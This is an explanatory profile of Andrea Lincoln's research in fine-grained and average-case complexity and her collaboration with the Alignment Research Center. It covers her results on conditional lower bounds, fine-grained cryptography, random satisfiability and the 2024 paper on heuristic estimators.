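# Andrea Lincoln: fine-grained complexity and work with the Alignment Research Center

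## Lincoln's career and her connection with the Alignment Research Center

Andrea Lincoln is a theoretical computer scientist and an assistant professor at Boston University. She works on computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory computers need to solve problems. In many of her papers, she studies whether some standard problem could be solved much faster than the best known method allows. She also co-wrote *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which came out of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Her co-authors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, wrote it as researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

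Complexity theory is relevant to the paper, which concerns a hypothetical algorithm that estimates mathematical quantities from arguments short of proof. Part of the paper deals with whether such an algorithm could run in a reasonable amount of time. ARC was also looking for people with this kind of training. In a June 2023 post, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, it explained that its research had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that applicants did not need to have worked on alignment before.

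### Education and posts

Lincoln earned her bachelor's degree at MIT in 2014, with a double major in mathematics and in electrical engineering and computer science. She stayed for a Master of Engineering, which she finished in 2015 under the algorithms researcher Erik Demaine. Their joint papers include one on Tetris with pieces of other sizes. She then went to Stanford, where she earned a master's degree in computer science in 2016 under Virginia Vassilevska Williams, a leading researcher in fine-grained complexity, which became Lincoln's own field. When Vassilevska Williams moved to MIT, Lincoln followed her there for the doctorate. These dates come from *Andrea Lincoln*, a University of Illinois profile from the fifth year of her PhD, which also lists a Stanford Graduate Fellowship in 2015, an MIT fellowship in 2017 and an invited "rising star" talk in 2019 at a workshop for women in theoretical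 computer science.

MIT dates Lincoln's doctoral thesis, *Applications of fine-grained complexity*, to September 2020. According to Boston University, she then held a postdoctoral fellowship with Barna Saha at UC Berkeley in 2020–2021 and joined the Boston faculty in 2023.

Neither that profile nor Lincoln's own page accounts for the two years in between. In 2022 she published two papers with Saha, as well as *Delegation for Search Problems* with Holmgren and Rothblum, but papers in this field often appear long after the work behind them, so they are poor evidence of where she was employed. The closest thing to a clue is a footnote in Eppstein, Lincoln and Vassilevska Williams's *Quasipolynomiality of the Smallest Missing Induced Subgraph* (2023), which puts her at Boston University but adds that she did the research while at MIT and Berkeley. That might mean she returned to MIT after 2021,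 or equally that she began the project as a doctoral student and finished it as Saha's postdoc.

Since July 2025 Lincoln has held a second public role, this one in AI safety. She is one of seven people on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The government announced her appointment in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, along with those of Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. The fund began with over £15 million and offers grants of up to £1 million, and in some cases more. The AI Security Institute now puts the fund at over £27 million and says the advisers guide the project's direction and research focus. In a short statement supporting the project, Lincoln favours provable guarantees of alignment.

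### Some terms from complexity theory

A program's running time is the number of basic steps it takes, as a function of the size n of its input. For example, 3-SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three different numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Checking every triple takes about n³ steps. A faster method sorts the list, then fixes one number and puts one marker at the bottom of the list and another at the top. If the fixed number and the two marked numbers add up to less than zero, the lower marker moves up; if they add up to more, the upper marker moves down. Each sweep takes about n steps and there are n numbers to fix, so the whole search takes about n² steps. For a list of a million numbers, that is about a trillion steps instead of a billion billion.

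Fine-grained complexity, Lincoln's specialty, is the study of that exponent, such as whether a problem needs n² steps or can be solved in n to the power 1.5. Its main tool is the reduction, a way to solve one problem with an algorithm for another. Suppose someone has a fast algorithm for deciding whether any three of n points in the plane lie on one line. They can use it to solve 3-SUM by turning each number x into the point (x, x³). The line from a's point to b's point has slope a² + ab + b², and the line from a's point to c's has slope a² + ac + c². The difference is (b − c)(a + b + c), so for three different numbers, the points line up exactly when the numbers add up to zero. The conversion takes only about n steps, so a fast algorithm for the geometry problem would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SUM. The geometry problem is therefore at least about as hard as 3-SUM.

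The 3-SUM conjecture holds that no algorithm can bring the exponent for 3-SUM below 2. If it is true, the reduction shows that no algorithm can do so for the points problem either. This is a conditional lower bound, a proof that a problem needs a certain running time if a stated conjecture is true. In her research summary for the University of Illinois, Lincoln listed 3-SUM as one of the three most studied conjectures in the field, along with all-pairs shortest paths (finding the shortest route between every two points of a network) and satisfiability (deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true). Researchers have used reductions to link hundreds of problems to a few such conjectures, so one unproved assumption can account for the difficulty of many problems.

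All of this concerns the worst case. A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on at least some inputs, which may be so contrived that they never arise in practice. Average-case hardness is a stronger condition, requiring the problem to be hard on typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution. *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers* (2025) describes the subject as the difficulty of solving a problem on, for example, at least 80% of the inputs of each size. Cryptography depends on this kind of hardness because a cipher must resist attack for typical keys, not just a few. Researchers usually establish it with a reduction from the worst case to the average case, which shows that an algorithm for typical inputs would yield an algorithm for all inputs.

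### ARC and the paper's other authors

Christiano founded ARC in 2021, after running the language model alignment team at OpenAI. ARC's stated mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests, and its approach is more mathematical than that of most groups in the field. Its researchers want to work out how an AI model behaves from the model's internal structure, whereas the usual method is to run the model on many inputs and look at the outputs.

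In its 2023 hiring notice, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) placed this work between formal proof and mechanistic interpretability. Machines can check formal proofs, which are final, but proofs about large neural networks are very hard to find. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into a program that people can read, allows for uncertainty but relies on human understanding. ARC wanted arguments that a machine could process and that later arguments could overturn.

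At the time, Christiano led the theory team, Xu and Hilton were its only other permanent members, and up to three temporary members worked with them. The group has grown slightly since. A guest with a background in statistical physics, who spent two weeks there in late 2025, wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ARC runs very much like an academic computer science lab, and that a typical day meant arguing with colleagues at a whiteboard about a combinatorics problem. This kind of work would be familiar to someone with Lincoln's training.

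Her four co-authors have changed jobs since they did the work. Christiano joined the US government in April 2024 as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as reported in Government Executive's *NIST adds 5 new members to its AI Safety Institute* (2024), so he was no longer at ARC when the paper appeared that October. He returned to ARC in August 2026 as executive director. He remains a technical adviser to the US institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He has also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and sits on the board's safety and security committee.

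Hilton was ARC's president before Christiano's return and is now its vice president of research. Neyman, the paper's corresponding author, was a full-time researcher there as of January 2026. Xu was one of the permanent members in 2023 but by then had become a research collaborator, the same title ARC gives Lincoln.

### Collaborator, visitor or employee

ARC has full-time staff researchers, visiting researchers and research collaborators. Visiting researchers come for a fixed period, which ARC now says is typically ten weeks, and the visit serves as a trial for both sides. Most team members started as visitors, and in 2023 ARC expected to invite about half of its visitors to join full-time. In January 2026, ARC's team page listed five full-time researchers and, separately, four research collaborators: Lincoln, Xu, the physicist Mike Winer and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

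ARC does not define "research collaborator" there, but the other people with that title suggest what it means. Winer was a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in late 2025 while officially affiliated with ARC, and he travelled to give talks about ARC's work. Xu used to be on ARC's permanent staff. So the title seems to cover anyone with a continuing tie to ARC who is not a full-time researcher there. It does not show whether ARC pays Lincoln or how much of her time the work takes.

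The 2024 paper fits this picture. Lincoln's only affiliation on it is Boston University. The affiliation alone is weak evidence, since academics usually list their employer at the time of publication, and someone on ARC's staff in 2023 could have left by October 2024. But Christiano was in that position, and he and his colleagues added a footnote to explain that he did his part while at ARC. Lincoln has no such footnote. Her place in the middle of the author list doesn't indicate how much she contributed, because the names are in alphabetical order.

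It is less certain when she did her share of the work. In its *Research update* on the paper, ARC dates most of the research to 2023, the year Lincoln joined Boston University after two years for which her profiles give no post. There is no evidence that she spent any of that gap at ARC, although the dates would allow it and ARC had temporary members then. She could also have worked with the group from Boston. In 2023 ARC preferred people who could work full-time in its Berkeley office, but it was willing to discuss remote and part-time arrangements.

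Neither Lincoln nor ARC has published an account of how the collaboration began. Her own page does not mention ARC, but little can be inferred from that because its publication list stops at 2022 and omits the joint paper. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes an informal route for at least one other theorist, who met Winer at a workshop, later took him out for pizza and received an invitation. Lincoln has one visible connection to ARC outside the paper, through Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sits on ARC's board and advises the Alignment Project with her. But the government appointed them both in 2025, well after the research for the paper, so this can't explain how she got involved.

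Apart from ARC, one sign of Lincoln's interest in neural networks is her statement that she worked on the Residual Stream Viewer, an online tool for looking inside GPT-2 small. Researchers often study this early OpenAI language model because it is small. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each one. Every layer of the network reads from this list, does some computation and adds the result back to the list. This running list is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into a prediction of the next token.

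A list of 768 numbers is hard to interpret directly, so the viewer treats each list as an arrow in 768-dimensional space. The user picks a direction in that space, and the tool colours each token blue or red depending on whether its arrow points that way or the opposite way. The ready-made directions come from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most. One of them, in the first layer, appears to separate auxiliary verbs such as "is" and "should" from proper nouns. Users can also blend directions with sliders, save the results with a description and try their own prompts.

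Adam Yedidia, who had written a 2020 paper with Lincoln on random satisfiability problems, announced the tool in *New tool* and published its code. He warns in the announcement that a direction may match a recognisable feature of the text without the network using it. He does not mention Lincoln, so the evidence for her part in the project is her own page. She gives no date for the project there, so it is unclear whether she was studying the internals of language models before she began working with ARC or only afterwards.

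## Fine-grained and average-case complexity: the ideas and Lincoln's results

When n is one million, a computer that does a billion steps per second needs about 17 minutes for n² steps and about 32 years for n³. Lincoln usually studies a problem's exponent by relating it to the exponent of another problem.

In fine-grained complexity, a reduction can't enlarge the input too much if it is to carry over a useful lower bound. The conversion from 3-SUM to points in the plane turns n numbers into n points, so the n² lower bound carries over. But if a conversion turns an input of size n into one of size N = n², the same bound shows only that the second problem needs about N steps, which is no more than the time needed to read the input. Classical complexity theorists can ignore this weakening of the bound because they mostly care whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time.

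### The three conjectures and their refutation

Dalirrooyfard, Lincoln and Vassilevska Williams (2020), in *New Techniques for Proving Fine-Grained Average-Case Hardness*, state the field's three main conjectures roughly as follows:

- 3-SUM on n numbers takes n^(2−o(1)) steps. The o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows, so it allows small savings, such as a factor of log n, but no lower exponent.
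- All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) on an n-node network takes n^(3−o(1)) steps.
- The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH): take formulas with n variables, built from clauses that each join at most k variables or their negations with "or". No constant saving ε > 0 lets algorithms decide satisfiability in 2^((1−ε)n) steps for every k.

All three hypotheses are false. In October 2026, Vassilevska Williams solved 3-SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995 (*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs*, 2026). Later that month, according to Voss's *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's models independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is also false.

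None of this makes computers noticeably faster. At n = one million, the new exponents save about 1% on 3-SUM and 0.7% on APSP, and constant factors could easily outweigh that gain. The satisfiability result is even further from practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only beyond 10^10000 variables.

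The theory is weaker, though, because a conditional lower bound proves nothing once its condition is false. Lincoln's reductions are still correct theorems, but how much they imply has changed, and that varies from paper to paper.

### Shortest cycles and paths in sparse graphs

Most real networks are sparse, as a road map is, with far fewer roads than pairs of towns. On a network with n nodes and m links, the standard algorithms for APSP and for finding the shortest cycle take about mn steps. When almost every pair of nodes has a link, mn and m^1.5 are both about n³. But on a network with a million nodes and a billion links, an algorithm that took m^1.5 steps would need about 3 × 10¹³ instead of 10¹⁵. In *Tight Hardness for Shortest Cycles and Paths in Sparse Graphs*, Lincoln, Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2017) gave a reason why nobody had found such an algorithm.

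Lincoln and her coauthors assumed the Min Weight k-Clique hypothesis. A k-clique is a set of k nodes that are all linked to each other, and the hypothesis holds that finding the one with the smallest total weight in a graph with n nodes takes n^(k−o(1)) steps, essentially as many as trying every set. Their theorem covers directed, weighted graphs with n nodes and m links, where m is about n^(1+1/ℓ) for any whole number ℓ ≥ 1. If an algorithm found the shortest cycle in such graphs in O(n² + mn^(1−ε)) time for some ε > 0, the hypothesis would be false for cliques of size 2ℓ + 1. An algorithm that solved all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) or any of several related problems that fast would have the same consequence.

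The case ℓ = 2 shows how the reduction works. Given a dense graph of N nodes, we want to find its lightest 5-clique, v₁ to v₅. The reduction builds a directed graph whose nodes are pairs, arranged in a ring of five layers, (v₁,v₂), (v₂,v₃), (v₃,v₄), (v₄,v₅) and (v₅,v₁). Two pairs in neighbouring layers can be linked when they agree on the node they share, so each link represents three consecutive nodes, and it is added only if those three are all connected in the original graph. One trip round the ring picks out five nodes. Any two positions on the ring are at most two steps apart, so every pair of the five nodes appears in some link and is therefore connected. If the links also carry the clique's weights, the lightest cycle gives the lightest clique. The new graph has about N² nodes and N³ links, so mn is N⁵, the time brute force takes on the original problem. An algorithm with a better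 exponent for cycles would therefore also improve on brute force for cliques.

The 2026 APSP algorithm disproves the hypothesis. It can find the lightest triangle in about n^2.9995 steps. To find a larger clique, one can try every choice of the other k − 3 nodes and look for the best triangle to complete each, which takes about n^(k−0.0005) steps. This doesn't make cycles easier to find, because the reduction only turns clique problems into cycle problems. The reduction is also still some evidence that finding the shortest cycle is hard, because an m^1.5 algorithm for it would lower the exponent for 5-cliques from 4.9995 to 4.5, a much larger drop than the one in October.

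For unweighted graphs, Lincoln and colleagues proved a lower bound of m^(2ω/3) for shortest cycle, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. The bound depends on a separate conjecture about unweighted cliques, which the refutations above do not affect. In 2017 researchers knew only that ω was between 2 and 2.373, so the bound could have been anywhere from m^1.33 to m^1.58. OpenAI has since proved that ω is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), so the bound is m^1.5.

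### Cryptography with a polynomial gap

Ordinary cryptography relies on problems that no attacker can solve in polynomial time. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, no such protection exists. In *Public-Key Cryptography in the Fine-Grained Setting*, LaVigne, Lincoln and Vassilevska Williams (2019) looked for cryptography that might remain secure even then, though with a smaller safety margin.

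They used Zero-k-Clique puzzles. Each puzzle is a graph with k groups of n nodes and random weights on its links. The task is to find a k-clique, with one node from each group, whose link weights add up to zero modulo some large number. The puzzle's maker can secretly plant a solution in it.

Suppose Alice and Bob want to agree on a secret key over a public channel. Each publishes a list of m puzzles, with solutions planted at √m random positions. Alice brute-forces Bob's puzzles only at the positions where she planted her own solutions, and Bob does the same with hers. On average, they both planted a solution at one position, and its number becomes the key. An eavesdropper, Eve, doesn't know where the solutions are planted, so she must work through the whole list.

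With k = 3 and n = 1,000, each list has n² puzzles, or a million. Alice takes n⁴ steps to write hers and another n⁴ to solve a thousand of Bob's, about 2 × 10¹² in all. Eve needs about n⁵ steps, or 10¹⁵. For k = 3 and any n, if honest users take N steps, Eve takes about N^1.25. The exponent approaches 1.5 for larger k, and a variant of the scheme comes close to 2.

The gap can only be polynomial, because Eve can always solve every puzzle herself and each one takes polynomial time. *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025) adds that a quadratic gap seems to be the limit for this design, which resembles a scheme Ralph Merkle proposed in the 1970s. Whether any fine-grained scheme can do better is an open problem. A quadratic gap gives little protection in practice. If honest users compute for one second at a billion steps per second, Eve needs about 32 years on one machine of that speed,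 but less than two weeks on a thousand.

The theorem applies beyond this example to any problem that is hard on average and has three properties. Solutions can be planted, finding the single solvable puzzle in a long list takes about as long as solving all of them, and a puzzle can be split into two random-looking puzzles that are both solvable or both unsolvable. LaVigne and colleagues showed that Zero-k-Clique qualifies if no algorithm whose running time has an exponent smaller than k can correctly tell, more than two-thirds of the time, whether a random puzzle has a solution.

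That assumption has now failed too, because Vassilevska Williams's method also speeds up Zero-k-Clique in the worst case, and therefore on random puzzles. The scheme could probably still work under a slightly weaker assumption, with a slightly smaller gap. The paper's one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, are safer because they only require that solving the puzzles takes noticeably more than linear time.

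A more awkward problem is that the scheme is limited in the case that originally motivated it, where ordinary one-way functions do not exist and fine-grained cryptography would be most useful. Alman, Huang and Yeo have shown that the average-case assumption about Zero-k-Clique is then false for large enough k, so the scheme can work only for small k, where its gap is smallest.

### Turning worst-case into average-case hardness

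LaVigne and colleagues had to assume that random puzzles are hard. Deriving this from worst-case hardness would be better, and a standard method does so for many counting problems.

One example is counting the triangles in a graph. The graph's adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for each unlinked pair. Nodes i, j and k form a triangle exactly when A_ij · A_jk · A_ik = 1, so the number of triangles is the sum of these products over all sets of three nodes. This sum is a polynomial f of degree 3 in the entries of A. The calculation uses remainders after division by a prime p, which form a finite field. If p is larger than the number of possible triangles, the remainder equals the true count.

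Suppose a solver computes f correctly for most random matrices but might fail on A. Choose a random symmetric matrix R with entries from 0 to p − 1, and ask the solver for f(A + tR) at t = 1, 2, 3 and 4. As a function of t this is a polynomial q(t) of degree at most 3, so four values determine it. Its value at t = 0 is f(A), the number we want, and interpolation gives

q(0) = 4q(1) − 6q(2) + 4q(3) − q(4).

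For example, suppose the graph is a single triangle, the matching entries of R are 2, 3 and 5, and p is 101. The four answers are then 72, 82, 9 and 33. The formula gives 288 − 492 + 36 − 33 = −201, which is 1 modulo 101, so the graph has one triangle.

Each of the four matrices is uniformly random on its own, because adding tR hides A completely. If the solver errs on at most 1/16 of inputs, the chance that any of the four answers is wrong is at most 4/16, so the result is right with probability at least 3/4. Repeating this with a fresh R and taking the most common answer makes the chance of error as small as we like. Counting on typical matrices is therefore about as hard as counting on the worst one, and the proof doesn't rely on any conjecture.

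This argument does not yet cover ordinary random graphs. The entries of A + tR range from 0 to p − 1, but a graph's adjacency matrix contains only 0s and 1s, and a solver for random graphs may fail on other inputs. Working modulo 2 would keep the entries at 0 and 1 but leave only two values of t, which is too few for the interpolation.

In 2019 Boix-Adserà, Brennan and Bresler found a way around this for cliques. They write each entry in binary, which turns a product of three b-bit numbers into a weighted sum of b³ products of single bits. If the nodes are split into three groups and each triangle has one node from each group, every term in the sum corresponds to counting triangles in an ordinary 0/1 graph. The solver must answer many more queries correctly, so for triangles its error rate must be below roughly 1 in (log n)³.

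Dalirrooyfard and colleagues turned this method into a general test in their 2020 paper. If a low-degree polynomial computes a problem's answer, and its variables split into groups so that every term uses exactly one variable from each, the problem is about as hard on random 0/1 inputs as in the worst case. They also extended the result from cliques to any small pattern and removed the need for groups in the random graph. They proved that, for solvers with a very small error rate, counting copies of a pattern in a random graph, where each link appears independently with a fixed probability, is at least as hard as counting them in a worst-case graph with groups.

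They also invented new problems to get closer to the field's core conjectures, because some core problems are easy on random inputs. One is Orthogonal Vectors, the problem of deciding whether two of n lists of 0s and 1s have no 1 in the same position. The 2020 paper gives a fast algorithm for counting such pairs on typical inputs. It replaces the problem with a "factored" version that compresses many vectors into one. If the first half can be 001 or 010 and the second half 010 or 110, one factored vector stands for four ordinary ones. Counting solutions to these factored problems is as hard on typical inputs as in the worst case. For one of them, a factored version of Zero-3-Clique, a lower bound of n^(3−o(1)) follows if any one of the three core conjectures is true. All three have since failed, though in 2020 it seemed likely that at least one was true.

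Hardness results for counting are not enough for cryptography, because the scheme with Alice and Bob depends on detecting whether a solution exists. *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers* describes proving average-case hardness for yes/no questions as a significant technical challenge. The 2020 paper makes some progress by showing that an algorithm that almost never errs when detecting zero-weight k-cliques in random graphs could also be used to count them. But the result allows too little error to base the encryption scheme on worst-case hardness.

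Lincoln has continued this work at Boston University. In *Average-Case Hardness of Parity Problems*, Dalirrooyfard, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) study problems of deciding whether the number of solutions is odd or even. To find the parity of the number of triangles in a graph A, they take four random graphs and add each of the 15 non-empty combinations of them to A modulo 2. This gives 15 random graphs whose triangle parities add up to that of A. If a solver errs on at most 1 in 64 random graphs, this method gives the right answer for A at least three-quarters of the time, and it doesn't need interpolation. The paper also gives the first average-case lower bounds above linear time for the parity versions of k-SUM (3-SUM with k numbers instead of three) and Orthogonal Vectors. These bounds apply to random inputs from specially designed distributions, and their exponents grow only like √k.

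*Worst-Case and Average-Case Hardness of Hypercycle and Database Problems* (Fu, Lincoln and Reyes, 2025), a second paper from that spring, extended the pattern-counting result to hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two nodes. A database table is much like a list of such links, since each row ties several values together. The paper showed that for queries counting matches across a fixed number of different tables, random databases are about as hard as the worst ones. The result depends on the query being a count, because listing the matches is often trivial on random data.

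### A faster algorithm for random formulas

In *Faster Random k-CNF Satisfiability*, Lincoln and Yedidia (2019) found a faster algorithm for satisfiability on random formulas in which every clause has k parts. As the number of clauses grows, these formulas go from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable. Lincoln and Yedidia studied formulas at the threshold between the two, which researchers believe are the hardest.

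An older algorithm by Uwe Schöning sets each variable to true or false at random, then searches nearby assignments by repeatedly picking an unsatisfied clause and flipping one of its variables. Most of these searches are wasted because no solution is near. Lincoln and Yedidia first count how many clauses the random guess satisfies, and search only if the number is unusually high. In an example with 16 variables and 163 four-part clauses, a random guess satisfies about 153 clauses on average, and they search only if it satisfies at least 156. This works because flipping a few variables of a solution leaves most clauses satisfied, so guesses near a solution tend to satisfy many clauses.

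The running time is 2^(n(1−Ω(log²k)/k)), where Ω means "at least a constant times". The best earlier algorithms for random formulas had log k in place of log²k. The algorithm is always correct when the formula has no solution, and its chance of missing a solution that exists shrinks exponentially as n grows.

In her thesis, Lincoln called this the fastest known algorithm for the problem. OpenAI's method is now faster for sufficiently large formulas, because it solves even worst-case formulas in subexponential time. Neither algorithm is practical. The proof for Lincoln and Yedidia's algorithm assumes k is at least 60, and a threshold formula with 60-part clauses has nearly 10¹⁸ clauses per variable.

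### The objection from unproved conjectures

Fine-grained complexity can be criticised for resting on unproven conjectures. Its defenders usually reply that nobody knows how to prove such lower bounds outright, and that the conjectures have good support. A typical example is the hyperclique conjecture, which Lincoln and her co-authors formalised in the sparse-graph paper. It holds that brute force is essentially the best way to find k nodes in a hypergraph such that every subset of a given size, three or more, forms a link. They argued that no faster algorithm was known, that the matrix methods used for ordinary cliques provably do not extend to this problem, and that a faster algorithm would also speed up several other notoriously hard problems.

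In her thesis, Lincoln also showed that the 3-SUM conjecture is equivalent to a version for algorithms with little memory, which she thought made the original more plausible. 3-SUM is now known to have a faster algorithm, so the equivalence implies that it has a faster low-memory one too.

After October 2026 it is hard to put much weight on decades of failed attempts as evidence for a conjecture. Having several conjectures was also less of a safeguard than it seemed, because the ones about 3-SUM, APSP and Zero-k-Clique were never independent. Vassilevska Williams needed only one new algorithm, for multiplying long, thin matrices, and existing reductions extended the improvement to all three problems. In a sense this vindicates the reductions, which had always implied that a breakthrough on one problem would carry over to others.

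Some assumptions have not been refuted. SETH implies the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, but the reverse is not known, so refuting SETH does not settle the conjecture. These results do not refute the hyperclique conjecture either, but it has lost some support because there is now a faster algorithm for finding cliques of an exact weight, one of the problems whose hardness it was supposed to support. The 2025 parity paper is more robust than most because one of its results requires only that k-SUM, k-clique or one of two similar problems has an exponent that grows in proportion to k. Reducing an exponent by 0.0008 does not affect that requirement.

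The worst-case to average-case reductions are safer still, because they compare a problem with itself. Counting triangles modulo p is about as hard for random matrices as for the worst ones, however hard that turns out to be. *Hardness Self-Amplification in Linear Algebra and Fine-Grained Cryptography* (2026) applies similar ideas to systems of linear equations, another possible foundation for cryptography. Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by a known vector takes about n² steps, while recovering the vector from the result takes about n^2.25 with the fastest general methods. If that gap is real for random matrices, it would give a fine-grained one-way function without relying on 3-SUM, APSP or SETH.

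## Heuristic estimators: the 2024 paper with ARC

A heuristic argument supports an estimate of a mathematical quantity without proving anything about it. Lincoln's paper with ARC is about how a computer program should turn such arguments into estimates, much as existing programs check formal proofs. The paper builds on an earlier ARC paper that she did not work on.

### The presumption of independence

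Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, explain the idea with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. It is extremely hard to prove how many there are, but easy to estimate. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would hold with probability 1/(ln N)², which gives about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N. The only unproved step is multiplying the two probabilities. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this step the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

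In this case there is a connection, because if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. A correction can also show that an estimate is entirely wrong. Without correction, the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime, but one of the two numbers is always even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

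Christiano, Neyman and Xu sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three-quarters of the conjectures. They acknowledge that this estimate is subjective, because they decided which arguments counted as convincing.

They wanted a program that could do the judging. A heuristic estimator G would take an expression Y and a set of arguments Π and return an estimate, written G(Y | Π). It would not look for arguments of its own, just as a proof checker does not look for proofs. The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have, and its authors knew of no estimator with all six. Two of them matter most for the later work:

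- Linearity: G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π) for any constants a and b.
- Respect for proofs: for any proof that Y ≥ 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of Y at or above zero, whatever other arguments come with it.

Some simple estimators violate linearity, such as one that always returns the midpoint between the best proven bounds. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator then returns 1/2 for each of the four products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but exactly one of the products is 1, so the true total is 1.

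The two properties are too weak, even together. In his doctoral thesis, Neyman described an algorithm that satisfies both when it estimates how often a logical circuit outputs 1, even though uninformative arguments change its estimates. The 2024 paper is a search for a further property that would rule out bad estimators.

### The principle of unpredictable errors

Christiano and colleagues, now including Lincoln and Hilton, start with Y, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120, which is tedious but not hard to compute. With no arguments, G should treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and return 20 × 4.5 = 90. If G then receives a computation showing that √101 is 10.049875…, with 5 as its sixth digit, the estimate should become 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The sixth digit of √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all 20 computations,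 the estimate is the true value, 78.

The first estimate was 12 too high, but this doesn't count against G, because nothing in its initial information pointed to a low total. The error would count against G if G could have predicted its direction, since it should then have adjusted the estimate. Similarly, a forecaster who knows they will raise their estimate of the chance of rain to 70% by this evening should say 70% now. The authors call this requirement the principle of unpredictable errors. Probability theory has an exact version for ideal reasoners, the law of iterated expectations, which gives the paper its title.

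Their most direct translation of that law is a property they call iterated estimation:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), where Π′ is a subset of Π.

The inner G uses all the arguments in Π, and the outer G uses only those in Π′. In the example, once G is given the digit of √101, it should estimate that its answer will be 90.5 once it is also given the digit of √102. That answer will in fact be 90, but G cannot determine this without the second computation.

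The other property, error orthogonality, also covers what G could learn from its estimates of other quantities:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, where Π₁ and Π₂ are subsets of Π.

The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y. The formula requires that, by G's own estimate, this error is uncorrelated with G's estimate of any other quantity X. Let X be the digit of √101, and suppose a faulty estimator receives it but still returns 90 for Y. Even without seeing the digit, one can predict that the estimate will tend to be too low when the digit is high and too high when it is low. The expected product of the error and the digit is 8.25, the variance of a random digit, when it should be 0. Adding a multiple of X to the estimate would improve it.

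Christiano and colleagues have two objections to their own definitions, and both arise because G has to estimate its own output. One is that an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation through a special rule. Whenever its input has the form G(Y | Π), it could ignore the extra arguments and return G(Y | Π′), even if its estimates were poor. Linearity and respect for proofs might rule this out, but the authors leave that open.

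The other objection is that these properties are little help in designing G. A designer would like to know what G should return for some simple expression, but even the simplest equation that follows from either property contains G's own code, which nobody has written yet.

### Accuracy and linear regression

To avoid nested G's, the authors replaced the outer G with an ordinary average over a chosen distribution D of expressions. An estimator f is X-accurate over D if

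E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where E is the average over D and X is a predictor, usually something cheap to compute that may carry information about Y. If X is the constant 1, the errors must average out to zero, which corresponds to iterated estimation. If X is f itself, the error must be uncorrelated with the estimate. The authors call this self-accuracy, and it corresponds to error orthogonality.

For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The estimator f = 3c₂ leaves out c₁, so its error is 2c₁. That error averages zero and is uncorrelated with 3c₂, so f passes both of these tests. But it is not c₁-accurate, because the average of 2c₁ · c₁ is 2, not 0. Adding 2c₁ to the estimate fixes this and makes it exact.

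In general, f is X-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce f's average squared error. Linear regression finds the weighted sum of several predictors that has the smallest average squared error, so the result is accurate for each predictor and for itself. No other weighted sum of these predictors is accurate for all of them.

This suggests merging arguments by computing an estimate from each one and combining the estimates by regression. The difficulty is finding the weights, which depend on how strongly the estimates correlate over D.

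### The product of normal variables

The authors first tried this on the average product of n normal variables with mean zero and known covariances. They chose the problem because it isolates multiplication, the hard part of estimating the average output of a computation built from additions and multiplications. Additions are easy to handle because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

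For four variables the answer is Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃, where Σ₁₂ is the covariance of the first and second variables. There is one term for each way to split the variables into pairs. Twenty variables give about 655 million terms, and computing the sum exactly is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, when any single solution is easy to check. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P.

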